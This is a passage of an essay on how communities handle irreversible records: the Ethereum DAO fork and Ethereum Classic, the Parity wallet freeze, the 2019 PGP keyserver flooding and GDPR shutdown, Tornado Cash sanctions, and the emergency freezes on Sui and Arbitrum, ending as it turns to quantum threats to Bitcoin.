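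Leaving Ethereum was easier than leaving most communities. Buterin (2016) noted in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both chains. A holder could therefore support either side, or wait to see which one did better. But a payment on one chain could sometimes be copied onto the other without the owner's approval, and the developers had not added protection against this before the fork.

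The thief kept the stolen coins on Ethereum Classic. In early September 2016 they made up about 5% of its supply, and the whole currency was worth $119 million, according to Morris (2016) in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum's Epic Fail*. Ethereum Classic was then worth roughly an eighth as much as the ether on the main chain. By 2025 it was worth less than 1% as much.

The Ethereum Classic community split from Ethereum to defend permanent records, but it has struggled to protect its own. A blockchain that relies on mining is secure only if no attacker can outcompute the honest miners, and most of the computing power had gone to Ethereum. In January 2019 attackers rewrote recent entries in Ethereum Classic's ledger and stole almost $500,000 by spending the same coins twice. Other attackers rewrote the ledger three times in August 2020. Ethereum Classic also had few developers, and one of its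 main teams, ETCDEV, ran out of money and closed in December 2018. Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, and some of them moved to Ethereum Classic, which made it harder to attack.

### The arguments over the fork

Supporters of the fork had practical reasons for it. The theft had harmed thousands of people, the thief's identity was unknown, and nobody could seize the money without changing the software. Ethereum also planned to replace mining with a system in which influence depends on how much ether people own. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) points out that a thief with about 5% of all ether would have been extremely influential in that system. Some supporters also hoped that solving the problem themselves would keep regulators away.

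Shortly after the theft, the legal scholar Primavera De Filippi made the best argument of principle for reversing it, in Vice. She wrote that blockchains had never removed the need for trust, since they depend on developers and miners, and that their purpose was to let people cooperate without a central authority. Permanence was a means to that end, but some members were treating it as a dogma. When a law's wording leads to an absurd result, a judge can follow its intention instead, but a computer can't. She argued that if no court could correct an obvious mistake on the blockchain, the people running it had a duty to do so, and couldn't blame the code because they were choosing to run it.

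Her argument explains why refusing to act is also a decision, but it requires a consensus, and a vote representing 4.5% of the ether doesn't establish one. It also gives little guidance when the intention is unclear. The DAO's terms stated that its code overrode any description of it in English, so some people, including whoever wrote an open letter supposedly from the attacker, maintained that there had been no theft. A literal reading of the terms supports this view, but it's hard to believe that many investors had knowingly agreed to let a stranger empty the fund.

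Ethereum Classic's supporters could oppose reversing the theft without defending the thief. In *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, Arvicco, one of its founders, compared "code is law" to the law of gravity. Gravity explains why a piano pushed out of a window falls, but it doesn't excuse the person who pushed it. Arvicco argued that transactions should be final and that victims should take thieves to court.

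Arvicco objected mainly to the lack of procedure. Ethereum had no body of law, judges or appeals process for deciding which thefts deserved a reversal. Arvicco thought an exception "just this one time" would be even worse than a formal system, because victims with influential friends would do better than everyone else. It would also give courts a reason to demand more reversals, since the developers could no longer claim that reversals were impossible. Krawisz, a Bitcoin advocate, added in *Who Controls Ethereum?* that developers with this power could invest in a project and then declare its behavior a bug if they lost money. He didn't accuse them of doing so, but thought that nobody should design a system that allowed it.

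The comparison with gravity is weak because Ethereum's members regularly change their software. A court can also do little about an anonymous thief whose money it cannot seize. But the objection about favoritism was strong, especially because several of the decision-makers had ties to the fund. The fork's supporters did not write rules for future cases, which could have answered that objection.

### Was it a state of exception?

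The legal theorist Carl Schmitt held that the sovereign is whoever decides when an emergency justifies suspending the normal rules. He was attacking Hans Kelsen, who wanted a legal order to rest on rules rather than anyone's personal will. In *Now the Code Runs Itself*, Reijers, Wuisman, De Filippi and colleagues (2018) apply this dispute to Ethereum. They reject Schmitt's politics, which led him to support the Nazis, but think his criticism identifies a real weakness in the idea that code can govern by itself.

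Reijers and colleagues argue that the theft disrupted the network's normal life, and that neither the code nor accepted procedures such as a soft fork could deal with it. A group of developers then effectively declared an emergency when they privately arranged for exchanges to halt trading, and the hard fork created a new order. Reijers and colleagues conclude that the core developers and the Foundation had been Ethereum's sovereign all along, and that users who installed the new software were "legitimising the decision that had been made on their behalf".

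The theory accounts well for the first month. The same small circle identified the emergency, proposed the remedies and set the timetable, and no rule gave them emergency power. But a sovereign's decisions should take effect, and the first one did not. Buterin proposed a soft fork within hours of the theft, and a blog post by three outside researchers ended the plan. The hard fork didn't bind everybody either, since Ethereum Classic's supporters kept their old rules, their coins and a working network. Reijers and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from a state, whose citizens usually can't leave and keep a working copy of it.

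The claim about a new order is the weakest part. The fork left Ethereum's general rules unchanged and gave the developers no standing power to move other people's money. The Foundation had great power to set the agenda, but its success still depended on miners, exchanges and users. If the Foundation was sovereign, it should also have been able to grant another exception when people close to it needed one in November 2017.

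### The Parity freeze and EIP-999

Gavin Wood, another of Ethereum's founders, co-founded Parity Technologies, which made a popular wallet that required several people to approve a payment. To save space, the wallets kept most of their code in one shared smart contract, known as a library. Parity had neglected to give the library an owner. On 6 November 2017 a user called devops199 took ownership of it and triggered its self-destruct function, apparently by accident. Every wallet that depended on the library stopped working, which froze about 514,000 ether, worth more than $150 million, in 587 wallets. None of it was stolen. More than half belonged to the Web3 Foundation, which Wood had helped set up to build another blockchain, Polkadot.

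Parity should have prevented the accident. Thieves had already stolen about 150,000 ether in July through a different flaw in its wallets. In August a contributor recommended a change that would have given the library an owner, but Parity treated the change as a convenience and postponed it.

The first attempt at a solution came in early 2018, when several developers whose projects had lost access to funds proposed a standard format for recovery requests, Ethereum Improvement Proposal 867 (EIP-867). It would have partly answered Arvicco's complaint about special treatment, but it did not settle who would approve requests. Yoichi Hirai, one of the editors who processed such proposals, feared that advancing it might break Japanese law and resigned from the role, and the proposal went no further.

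In April 2018 Afri Schoedon of Parity proposed EIP-999, which dealt only with the frozen wallets. It would have put a repaired copy of the library at the old address so that the owners could use their ether again. This was a smaller intervention than the DAO fork, because it would have moved no balances and nobody else had a claim to the ether. Opponents said it was still a bailout for a well-connected company that had made an avoidable mistake, and that other people who had lost ether through faulty code were getting nothing.

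Ether holders voted on EIP-999 for a week, and about 55% of the participating ether opposed it, while 39% supported it. Turnout was again only a few percent of the supply, so the vote measured general opinion no better than the 2016 vote had. But refusing the change required less evidence of support than the 2016 fork had, because only a change to the software needs active support. Parity announced that it would not split the chain over the issue, and Ethereum's developers never included EIP-999 in an upgrade.

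### Whether the exception became a precedent

The two decisions are hard to reconcile on principle. If sympathy for innocent owners justified the DAO fork, it should also have justified EIP-999, especially as EIP-999 would have harmed nobody directly. Practical differences explain the outcomes better. The DAO had held 14% of all ether and had thousands of investors, while Parity's frozen wallets held about half a percent, much of it belonging to one organisation. The thief was also close to being able to withdraw the stolen DAO ether, so a long debate would have let the thief keep it. The Parity ether would stay frozen however long the debate lasted, so opponents of EIP-999 could take their time.

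Members had also seen a contested hard fork split the network. In 2016 they could hope that the losing chain would disappear, but by 2018 Ethereum Classic had survived for almost two years, and every rescue proposal risked another split.

The DAO fork broke the norm against interfering with applications, but it seems to have strengthened support for that norm within Ethereum. In his 2017 essay, Buterin listed non-interference among the established norms that should count in governance decisions. In 2019 he asked his Twitter followers how much ether a hack would have to affect before they would support a similar fork. Of the almost 14,600 people who answered, 63% chose "intervention is never ok", according to The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork*. An online poll about a hypothetical theft is weak evidence, since people may feel differently when their own money is missing, but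 the result is consistent with the previous year's vote.

Other blockchain communities drew a different lesson from the DAO reversal than Ethereum did. In 2022 members of Juno, a smaller blockchain, voted to confiscate coins from an investor who they believed had collected too many free ones, although the investor had exploited no flaw in the code. CoinDesk (2022) described the method as essentially the one Ethereum had used after the DAO theft. A copying error then sent the confiscated coins to an address nobody could use. Similar disputes followed over an emergency freeze on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, and a proposal to freeze old bitcoins before someone can steal them with a quantum computer.

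## PGP's keyservers give up permanent records, 2019 to 2021

PGP's users had a permanent public record more than a decade before the first blockchain. It was a directory of public keys, kept on volunteers' servers around the world, and its rules forbade deletion. Anyone could write to it for free, whereas writing to Ethereum's ledger costs money. In June 2019, vandals used this open access to make several well-known people's keys almost unusable. Two years later, the pool of servers that many programs had used by default closed because of requests under European privacy law.

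### The web of trust and its servers

Anyone who wants to encrypt a message to Alice needs her real public key. An attacker who passes off a different key as hers can read the message. To prevent this, web browsers trust a built-in list of organisations that vouch for websites' keys. PGP's users instead vouch for each other's keys. They check a friend's key, ideally in person, and attach a signature to it.

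Robert Hansen maintained the FAQ for GnuPG, the main free program for PGP-style encryption. In *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, Hansen (2019) explained that he had checked John Hawley's key and Hawley had checked H. Peter Anvin's. To write to Anvin, Hansen could download all the keys listed under Anvin's name and choose the one that Hawley had signed. Many such links make up the web of trust.

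Keyservers store keys and signatures so that strangers can find them. The first opened at MIT in 1994, and by the early 2000s ten or more synchronized servers held over 1.4 million keys, according to *Rethinking OpenPGP PKI and OpenPGP Public Keyserver* (Yamane, Wang and colleagues, 2018). The servers also spread revocations, the notices that owners publish when a key is no longer safe to use. They did not check who uploaded what, so anyone could add a key in Alice's name or attach a signature to her real key without asking her.

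Hansen, who joined the PGP community in 1992, recalled that its members feared a repressive government would force a server's operator to replace someone's key with one the government chose, which would let the police read that person's mail. So they decided that servers could add information but "never, ever, ever" remove it. The servers regularly compared their directories and filled in whatever was missing, so if a government made one operator delete a key, the next comparison with a server abroad would restore it.

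### The flood of June 2019

In June 2019 someone attached about 55,000 junk signatures to the key of Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a Debian developer, and almost 150,000 to Hansen's. Gillmor's key grew to 17 megabytes and Hansen's to about 60. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda examined the damage and concluded that the attacker had generated many keys, signed the target with each and thrown them away. He pointed out in *Hello World, and OpenPGP Is Broken* that the system was designed to allow this. anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* soon listed ten flooded keys, including Philip Zimmermann's and the Tor Browser developers' key, each with about 100,000 signatures.

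The PGP standard sets no limit on signatures, and the servers could handle about 150,000 per key, but GnuPG could not. For some lookups, its work grew with the square of the number of signatures. Anarc.at considered roughly 1,000 signatures the most a key could reasonably have, and a key with 150,000 would take about 22,500 times as much work as that. None of this work was cryptography, because GnuPG didn't have the keys needed to check the junk signatures. Gillmor, writing as dkg, reported in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that checking his signature on a piece of code now took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

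A single flooded key also slowed work with every other key on the same computer. At least six people Gillmor knew lost hours of work, and some thought they had lost their encrypted email for good, although he knew of no permanent loss of data. Hansen worried about a worse attack, in which someone flooded the key that a Linux distribution used to sign its software. Computers that refreshed the key could then not install updates.

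Flaws in GnuPG caused much of the damage. Sequoia was a newer program started by former GnuPG employees. Neal (2019), one of its founders, reported that it took 5.1 seconds to import Hansen's key, compared with about 0.1 for a normal one, and that it didn't slow down noticeably when working with other keys. Better software would have reduced the flood to a nuisance, but people would still have had to download 60 megabytes of junk to get one key.

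### Why the servers stayed vulnerable

The obvious repairs to the servers had serious flaws. Gallagher (2019) warned in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* that if only some servers rejected junk, one permissive server would be "a backdoor into the entire system". If servers limited the number of signatures on a key, an attacker could fill the key up to the limit, and its owner could then add nothing more, not even a revocation. The Gentoo Linux developer Michał Górny rejected two other ideas in *SKS poisoning, keys.openpgp.org / Hagrid and other non-solutions* (mgorny, 2019). Servers could require every signature to come from a key they already held, but the attacker could upload those keys too. Blocking flooded keys would shut out the victims.

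A real solution therefore required new software on every server, and one participant in the mailing-list discussion *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* counted about 220 servers. The existing software, SKS, had begun as a demonstration for Yaron Minsky's doctoral thesis. It was written in OCaml, an uncommon programming language, and Hansen knew of nobody in the community who felt qualified to overhaul the software. Nobody could order the operators to upgrade, either, because the founders had deliberately avoided creating a central authority that governments could pressure.

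The flaw was already known. Neal noted that someone had published an attack in 2013, and vandals had put about 5,000 junk signatures on the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's lead developer. Hansen objected to the charge that the volunteers had done nothing for a decade, saying they had studied the problem and concluded that they lacked the people and money to solve it. He compared blaming them to blaming a doctor for a polio epidemic after she had spent ten years begging for vaccine.

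Neal thought Hansen blamed the attacker too much. He argued that PGP is supposed to protect people from hostile governments, so its tools should survive vandalism, and if they don't, "the community should take responsibility for their failings". Gillmor, although a victim, largely agreed, and wrote in *Community Impact of OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, "As an engineering community, we failed". Hansen's defence works well for the servers' unpaid operators but less well for GnuPG, which employed two full-time developers and a contractor.

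Valsorda also questioned whether nobody was in charge. Most users reached the servers through a shared internet address for a pool that Kristian Fiskerstrand ran alone. He could presumably have pressured the other operators by removing servers from the pool if they failed to upgrade. But he couldn't have stopped the removed servers from exchanging data with the rest, and the operators would first have needed repaired software to install.

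### A server that asks for consent

Developers from Sequoia and two other projects had launched a replacement server, keys.openpgp.org, on 12 June 2019, before news of the flood broke. They wanted to solve the old network's problems with abuse, speed and privacy.

Its software, Hagrid, lets anyone download the cryptographic part of a key, including any revocation, but publishes the owner's name and email address only after the owner confirms the address by email. The owner can have the name and address removed at any time. Each address leads to only one key. At first, the server published no signatures by other people, which made flooding impossible but also removed the web of trust. One user signed a colleague's key and uploaded it for the rest of the room, but when they downloaded the key, the new signature was gone (zerokspot's *Signed GPG keys and keyservers* (2019)).

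GnuPG made a similar change on 9 July. By default, its new version ignored other people's signatures on any key from a keyserver, according to Koch's (2019) *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*. Users could restore the old behaviour with one line in a settings file. Gillmor had told Koch that an earlier form of this remedy was not "an appropriate fix".

Arch Linux undid GnuPG's change within two days. Its users rely on signatures from a few master keys to recognise software from new members of the packaging team, and the update would have removed those signatures. In the bug report *[gnupg] 2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman* (Schwartz, 2019), the developer who reported the problem complained that people had known about the flaw for years and that GnuPG had acted only once it made headlines.

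Górny objected mainly that people would take a confirmed email address on keys.openpgp.org as proof that a key was genuine. An attacker who broke into someone's mailbox, or into the server, could then publish a forged key that people would trust. Valsorda expected the server to become a trusted authority without any technical means of holding it to account. Neal partly agreed, writing that looking up keys on such a server "centralizes trust" and that he would have preferred other methods if more people had used them.

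These critics were right about the risk, but the web of trust had protected fewer people than its reputation suggests. Valsorda had seen it work only among Debian's developers, while other people exchanged keys in advance or trusted the first one they found. An email check is an improvement for someone who would have trusted the first key. The web of trust also reduced privacy. *SoK*, a 2020 survey of PGP's standards (and the third work here with that short title), points out that the signatures on public servers showed everyone who had vouched for whom. Losing these signatures mainly affected groups such as Arch and Gentoo, which used signatures from central keys to authenticate their developers.

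The new server also worked badly with GnuPG, which doesn't import keys that have no name or address. GnuPG users therefore couldn't receive a revocation from keys.openpgp.org if the key's owner had never confirmed an address. The server's team wrote a GnuPG patch that Debian and Fedora adopted, but GnuPG's developers rejected it in March 2020.

### Privacy law closes the pool

On 21 June 2021 the old pool's shared address stopped working. A notice on its website gave the reason as "even more GDPR takedown requests", according to Fleisher (2021), in *shutdown of pgpkeys.co.uk and pgpkeys.uk*. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right in many cases to have their personal data erased. Fiskerstrand couldn't grant these requests because he had no power over the other operators. Asked who had made the decision, Gallagher (2021), in *recommendation for key servers*,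 answered that Fiskerstrand had run the service alone and that it had become less worthwhile as more programs switched to keys.openpgp.org.

The servers behind the shared address could continue without it, and Fleisher promised to keep his running, but other operators gave up. In May 2022, the operators of one free server closed it because they couldn't afford the legal costs of a takedown request (*keyserver.insect.com GDRP takedown request*, 2022).

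The founders had expected governments to demand the deletion of dissidents' keys, but they had not imagined ordinary people asking to remove their own names. A server that can never delete anything cannot comply with either request. Although the flood of junk data had damaged the case for permanent records, the privacy requests did more to end them, because better software could have handled the flood but could not have made undeletable records comply with a right to erasure.

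### What runs now

The synchronizing network survived, although Hansen had predicted that it could not be saved. Most of its operators moved to Hockeypuck, a more modern program that can delete and block keys. The network had 21 public servers in January 2025, down from a peak that one operator estimated at more than 100, and was still running in August 2026.

Hockeypuck also addresses the problem with size limits. If an attacker fills up a key, its owner can replace or delete it by sending a request signed with that key. Koch said in 2021 that there had been little follow-up to this feature. That July he changed GnuPG's default keyserver to one run by the makers of Ubuntu Linux, a change that GnuPG's *Noteworthy changes in version 2.2.29* (2021) called temporary.

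Every modern keyserver now honours deletion requests, according to pgpkeys.eu's *The State of the Keyservers in 2024*. It adds that no court has tested the servers' legal grounds for publishing personal data. Servers that verify addresses rely on consent, and the rest claim to serve the public interest.

Koch (2025) wrote in *Infrastructure support for GnuPG post-quantum keys* that "the concept of public keyservers is dead" and thought that only revocations still justified a shared network. Other developers are still working on keyservers, and in May 2026 Shaw, Gallagher and Huigens (2026) produced a draft standard, *OpenPGP HTTP Keyserver Protocol*, for how programs communicate with them.

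### Signatures that the owner approves

The most promising way to restore the web of trust is to let the owner of a key decide which signatures to publish. *First-Party Approved Third-Party Certifications in OpenPGP* (Gillmor, 2024) describes a scheme for this. Alice sends her key to Bob, who checks it, signs it and sends it back. If she wants to publish his signature, she adds a short digital fingerprint of it to a list of approved signatures and signs the list. Servers remove every signature that isn't on the list. Each approval takes 32 bytes with a common type of fingerprint. Alice can withdraw an approval by publishing a newer list.

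Under this scheme, an attacker can still create 150,000 signatures, but the servers won't distribute them. Anyone can still vouch for Alice, but they need her agreement to do so publicly. This gives up much less than removing all signatures does, and honest signers have little reason to object.

Progress has been slow because both the servers and users' programs have to support the scheme. Gillmor asked for it in GnuPG in September 2019, and his draft expired in March 2025 without becoming a standard. Hagrid now publishes signatures that owners have approved. pgpkeys.eu's *Keyserver Updates and Roadmap, December 2025* (2025) listed similar controls for Hockeypuck among its plans for 2026 and 2027. People also lost a network that any volunteer could join, and Hagrid's developers have not restored it. They hope to add more servers someday, but probably only with chosen operators, because an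 open network would have to share everyone's email addresses.

### Whether members consented

Nobody held a vote on any of the main changes between 2019 and 2021. Developers changed the defaults in their programs, and Fiskerstrand closed the pool. Only users who knew about GnuPG's new default could reverse it.

The best evidence of consent is that people confirmed 70,000 email addresses on keys.openpgp.org in its first three months and 100,000 in its first five. Confirming an address takes some effort, so this is better evidence than continued use alone. But the service's news page, *keys.openpgp.org governance* (2023), credits much of the growth to a popular Mac program whose update included the confirmation step. Those users had agreed to publish their addresses, but they had not necessarily agreed to give up the web of trust.

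Many of the old network's operators left, and most of those who stayed adopted software that can delete records. Arch kept the signatures it needed by changing its own copy of GnuPG. No group like Ethereum Classic seems to have formed to defend the rule against deletion, which suggests that few members still valued permanence for its own sake. Some may also have been too tired of the old software to fight for it.

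Formal voting came later, and only for the replacement server, keys.openpgp.org. People at a 2022 meeting on email encryption set up an organisation to govern it, with a board of three to five members. Under the organisation's constitution, as summarised in *Request for Comment*, individuals who are active in the PGP community can vote. In 2026 the organisation's voters renamed it the OpenPGP Organization. Developers who dislike the server's policies can now vote for a different board, but people who only use PGP still have no vote.

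## Sanctions, emergency freezes and Bitcoin's quantum deadline, 2022 to 2026

The old PGP keyservers couldn't comply with privacy law because nobody could delete a record from all of them. In August 2022, a year after the keyserver pool closed, Ethereum faced a similar conflict when the US government sanctioned a program on the network that nobody could switch off. Many of the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks began leaving out the program's transactions, but the network's rules stayed the same. Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, had a group that could intervene, and in 2026 that group twice moved stolen money without the thief's key. Bitcoin's developers are now debating a much larger freeze that would apply to everyone who misses a deadline.

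### Tornado Cash

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who learns which address belongs to a person can see everything that person has done with it. Tornado Cash, a mixing service launched in 2019, hides the link between deposits and withdrawals. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and keeps a secret code. To withdraw the money later to a new address, the user submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows the code for one of the deposits without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change the smart contracts that hold the deposits.

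On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. That $7 billion was roughly everything that had ever passed through the mixer, and Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, could link about $1.5 billion of it to crime. That was still a large sum, and the Treasury reasonably complained that the service had no effective controls against thieves.

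GitHub removed the code, and Dutch police arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev. Someone mocked the sanctions by sending small amounts of ether from the mixer to celebrities, who could not refuse it.

The sanctions also affected Ethereum itself. In September 2022, validators replaced miners in adding blocks to its blockchain. Most validators don't choose the transactions themselves but take the best-paying block from specialist companies, which deliver it through intermediaries called relays. The largest relay, run by the company Flashbots, refused blocks that contained transactions with sanctioned addresses. The share of blocks that came through relays with such a policy peaked at 79% on 21 November 2022, according to the tracking site MEV Watch. *Blockchain Censorship*, a 2023 paper by Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues, attributed 46% of the blocks it studied to companies or validators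 that meant to comply with the sanctions. Both figures measure policies. Most of these blocks had no transactions to leave out, because few people were using Tornado Cash at any given moment.

The practical effect was a short delay. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If 79% of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits about five blocks on average (1 ÷ 0.21), or just under a minute. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that the average wait for Tornado Cash transactions rose from about 16 seconds in August 2022 to 29 seconds in November. The promise that anyone could use Ethereum survived because a minority of validators kept including all transactions. If all of them had joined the majority, Tornado Cash transactions would have been blocked entirely.

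### How Ethereum's members resisted

Ethereum's members disagreed about how to treat validators that complied with the sanctions, though none lost a deposit for it. In August 2022, Vitalik Buterin answered a Twitter poll by saying he would regard censorship by large validators as an attack on Ethereum and would support destroying their deposits. In October he was more lenient towards validators that merely left transactions out of their own blocks, and warned against turning the community into "the morality police".

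Developers instead made it easier not to comply. Flashbots published its relay's code, other groups started relays that did not filter transactions, and by February 2023 the share of blocks from filtering relays had fallen to about 47%. Researchers later proposed a more lasting defence called FOCIL. A small, randomly chosen committee of validators would list waiting transactions, and the other validators would reject any block that omitted them despite having room. This would prevent the companies that assemble blocks from excluding anyone on their own.

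Six users, funded by the exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury in September 2022. They lost at first, but a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. The law let the Treasury block foreigners' property, and the court held that the mixer's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

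In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

This was almost entirely misuse by others, and Ethereum's members lost little by keeping their commitment. Most of the harm fell on people whose stolen money became harder to trace. The appeals court's reasoning also gave developers an incentive to give up control, because a contract that someone could still change would have been easier to treat as that person's property.

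### The Cetus theft on Sui

In May 2025 a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the smaller blockchain Sui, and moved some $60 million of it to Ethereum. Within hours, Sui's validators began ignoring transactions from the thief's addresses, which trapped the other $162 million.

This freeze was more practical than the one Ethereum's developers had abandoned in 2016, because Sui's validators only had to check who had signed a transaction, which takes almost no computation.

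A week later, validators holding 90.9% of the voting power approved an upgrade that moved the trapped money to a wallet shared by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security firm. The foundation abstained. Turnout was far higher than in either of Ethereum's votes on rescues, but only validators could vote, and there were just over a hundred of them.

### How Arbitrum moved the stolen ether

Arbitrum is a layer 2, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and regularly records the results there. On 18 April 2026 a thief attacked a bridge belonging to KelpDAO, which issued rsETH, a token representing deposited ether. A bridge lets people use a token on several blockchains by locking it on one and releasing it on another. KelpDAO's bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm messages between chains, and the thief got it to approve a false one. That released 116,500 unbacked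 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The thief used them as collateral to borrow about $236 million in ether, mostly from the lending service Aave, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Travers Smith.

About 30,766 of the stolen ether, worth $71 million, ended up at an address on Arbitrum. Two days after the theft, Arbitrum's Security Council moved it out of the thief's reach. The council's announcement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), gives the time as 11:26 pm Eastern on 21 April. The date must be a mistake for 20 April, because The Block published *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) at 12:26 am Eastern on the 21st. The freeze was therefore at 03:26 UTC on 21 April.

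Only the thief had the private key needed to sign a payment from that address, so the council changed the software that checks for that signature. A contract on Ethereum called the Inbox passes instructions to Arbitrum. The council replaced it with a version that could send an instruction in someone else's name, used that version to move the ether from the thief's address to a new one, and then restored the original. It did all this in a single transaction, so nobody else could use the altered contract. The ether could leave its new address only with approval from Arbitrum's governance.

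Members of the Ethereum community had been able to refuse the DAO fork by keeping their old software. On Arbitrum, nine of the council's twelve members could make the change without anyone else doing anything. Users who objected could move their money to another network, but they had no unaltered version of Arbitrum to stay on.

### Where the council's power came from

Holders of ARB, the network's voting token, elect the council. Arbitrum's constitution lets nine council members change the software without delay in a "true security emergency", such as a critical vulnerability in the network. The council had already used this power in October 2025 to repair a software bug about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation raised the alarm (*Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025). A month after the KelpDAO freeze, it fixed a flaw in the contracts that carry out governance decisions, according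 to its 24 May report, also titled *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026).

The KelpDAO theft was a different kind of emergency, because Arbitrum itself was working properly. The flaw was in another project's bridge, and the money belonged to that project's users and lenders. The council clearly had the authority to change the contracts, but it is debatable whether the constitution meant that power to be used against thieves. Travers Smith thought the power was part of the network's design but that many users may not have known about it.

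The council said it had acted "with input from law enforcement as to the exploiter's identity". LayerZero, whose messaging system the bridge used, had already suggested the thieves were probably the Lazarus Group. In its statement, the council didn't mention a court order or a request to freeze the money, although one member of Arbitrum's forum assumed the authorities had requested the freeze. A council member described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political" before the decision.

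### The argument over neutrality

Many members thanked the council. One wrote on the forum that everybody had known about the council's powers and that those powers had reduced the losses from the theft. Haseeb Qureshi, an investor, argued more generally that "decentralization is not a suicide pact." The freeze was also limited to one address, and it left the final decision to a vote.

The critics were mostly worried about future freezes. *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) quotes Michael Egorov, the founder of the exchange Curve, as saying that a chain whose council can freeze anyone is "not neutral infrastructure". If nine people can take money from North Korea, a government can order them to take it from a dissident. Robby Greenfield, who supported the freeze, pointed out on the forum that the council had shown it could impersonate any address.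 Removing the special function afterwards did little to limit this power, because the council could add it back at any time.

Camila Russo proposed setting rules in advance so that the council would act only on objective triggers, such as analysts using a published standard to trace funds to a sanctioned group. Token holders would have to approve each freeze within a fixed period, or it would lapse. Other networks could have no council, and users would know which kind they were choosing. Several forum members asked for a similar policy. Russo's proposal resembles the procedure Arvicco had found missing in 2016, one that doesn't depend on who the victims are. It would not satisfy Egorov, because the council could still break its rules, but it would make abuse much easier to recognise.

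### Who gets the money

On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and three other companies proposed giving the frozen ether to DeFi United, a fund collecting money for the victims. Freezing it had taken one transaction, but Aave Labs (2026) estimated that the public process for returning it, with votes and mandatory waiting periods, would take about 49 days.

American lawyers then posted on the forum on behalf of clients who had won judgments against North Korea over unrelated attacks and abuses. The judgments were worth about $877 million before interest, and the clients had never been able to collect. The lawyers argued that if North Korea had stolen the ether, it had an interest in it that its creditors could claim. On 1 May they served a notice forbidding "Arbitrum DAO", the collective name for the token holders, to move the money. The notice, posted in *Approve Release of Frozen ETH* (2026),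 warned that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court. The lawyers were now using the attribution to North Korea, which had helped to justify the freeze, to stop the victims of the theft from getting their money back.

Aave asked a federal court in New York to lift the notice, arguing that a thief doesn't own what he steals. According to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* (2026), Aave also argued that nobody had proved North Korea was responsible. The first argument seems stronger, since the depositors' claim doesn't depend on who robbed them.

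In a preliminary vote that ended in early May, 90.96% supported the release, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Some delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, supported it only if they received protection from lawsuits, which the proposal had offered to the foundation, the developers and the council but not to delegates. At least one delegate abstained because of the legal risk.

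On 8 May the judge allowed a binding vote on a different plan, which would send the ether to Aave's American company. The company would have to hold it under the same restrictions, and nobody would break the law by voting. The order did not decide who owned the money, according to The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote*. The vote was due to close on 28 May (*26 May, 2026*, a list of active votes on the forum), and even if the plan passed, the waiting periods meant the ether could not move before mid-June.

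L2BEAT, a group that monitors layer 2 networks, voted in favour and denied that the court had forced the outcome. Later in the same thread, it wrote that governance had chosen the most reasonable course available. Governance did have a choice, since delegates could have voted no, but the court had taken away the option they originally approved, which was to send the money straight to the recovery fund. The court could give orders to Arbitrum's token holders because they controlled the frozen ether, whereas the mixer's developers had no control over their contracts, which helped defeat the sanctions.

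### The second freeze

On 29 October 2026 thieves stole billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from Binance, a large exchange. Within about a day the council used the same method to freeze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together worth roughly $30 million. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, reported renewed questions about who controls the network's upgrades. As the critics had predicted, the first freeze became a precedent, although so far the council has followed it only in response to another large theft.

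Binance asked for the money back on 5 November. It promised unlimited compensation to the foundation, the developers and the council's members if anyone sued them, according to the Taiwanese news site 品傳媒 (2026). By early December the binding vote had passed its quorum of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour (CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026)). That is about 1.6% of the 10 billion ARB created at the network's launch, an even smaller share than voted on the DAO fork. Without the freeze, the thief could also have voted with the stolen ARB, which equalled half the quorum.

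The thieves swapped most of the coins they had stolen on another blockchain, Solana, for bitcoin, apparently aware that no council can freeze it. Binance has had to pursue stolen bitcoin by obtaining court orders in Abu Dhabi and attaching notices to Bitcoin transactions, as Thompson (2026) describes in *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*.

### Why quantum computers threaten bitcoins

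Bitcoin users have long treated it as a rule that nobody freezes anyone's coins. Some of Bitcoin's best-known developers now want an exception because of quantum computers, which use quantum physics to solve certain mathematical problems much faster than ordinary computers.

Bitcoin uses pairs of keys, as PGP does. The owner of a coin signs payments with the private key, and everyone else checks them with the public one. Unlike an ordinary computer, a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out the private key from the public one, and whoever ran it could then spend the coins. No machine is known to be powerful enough yet.

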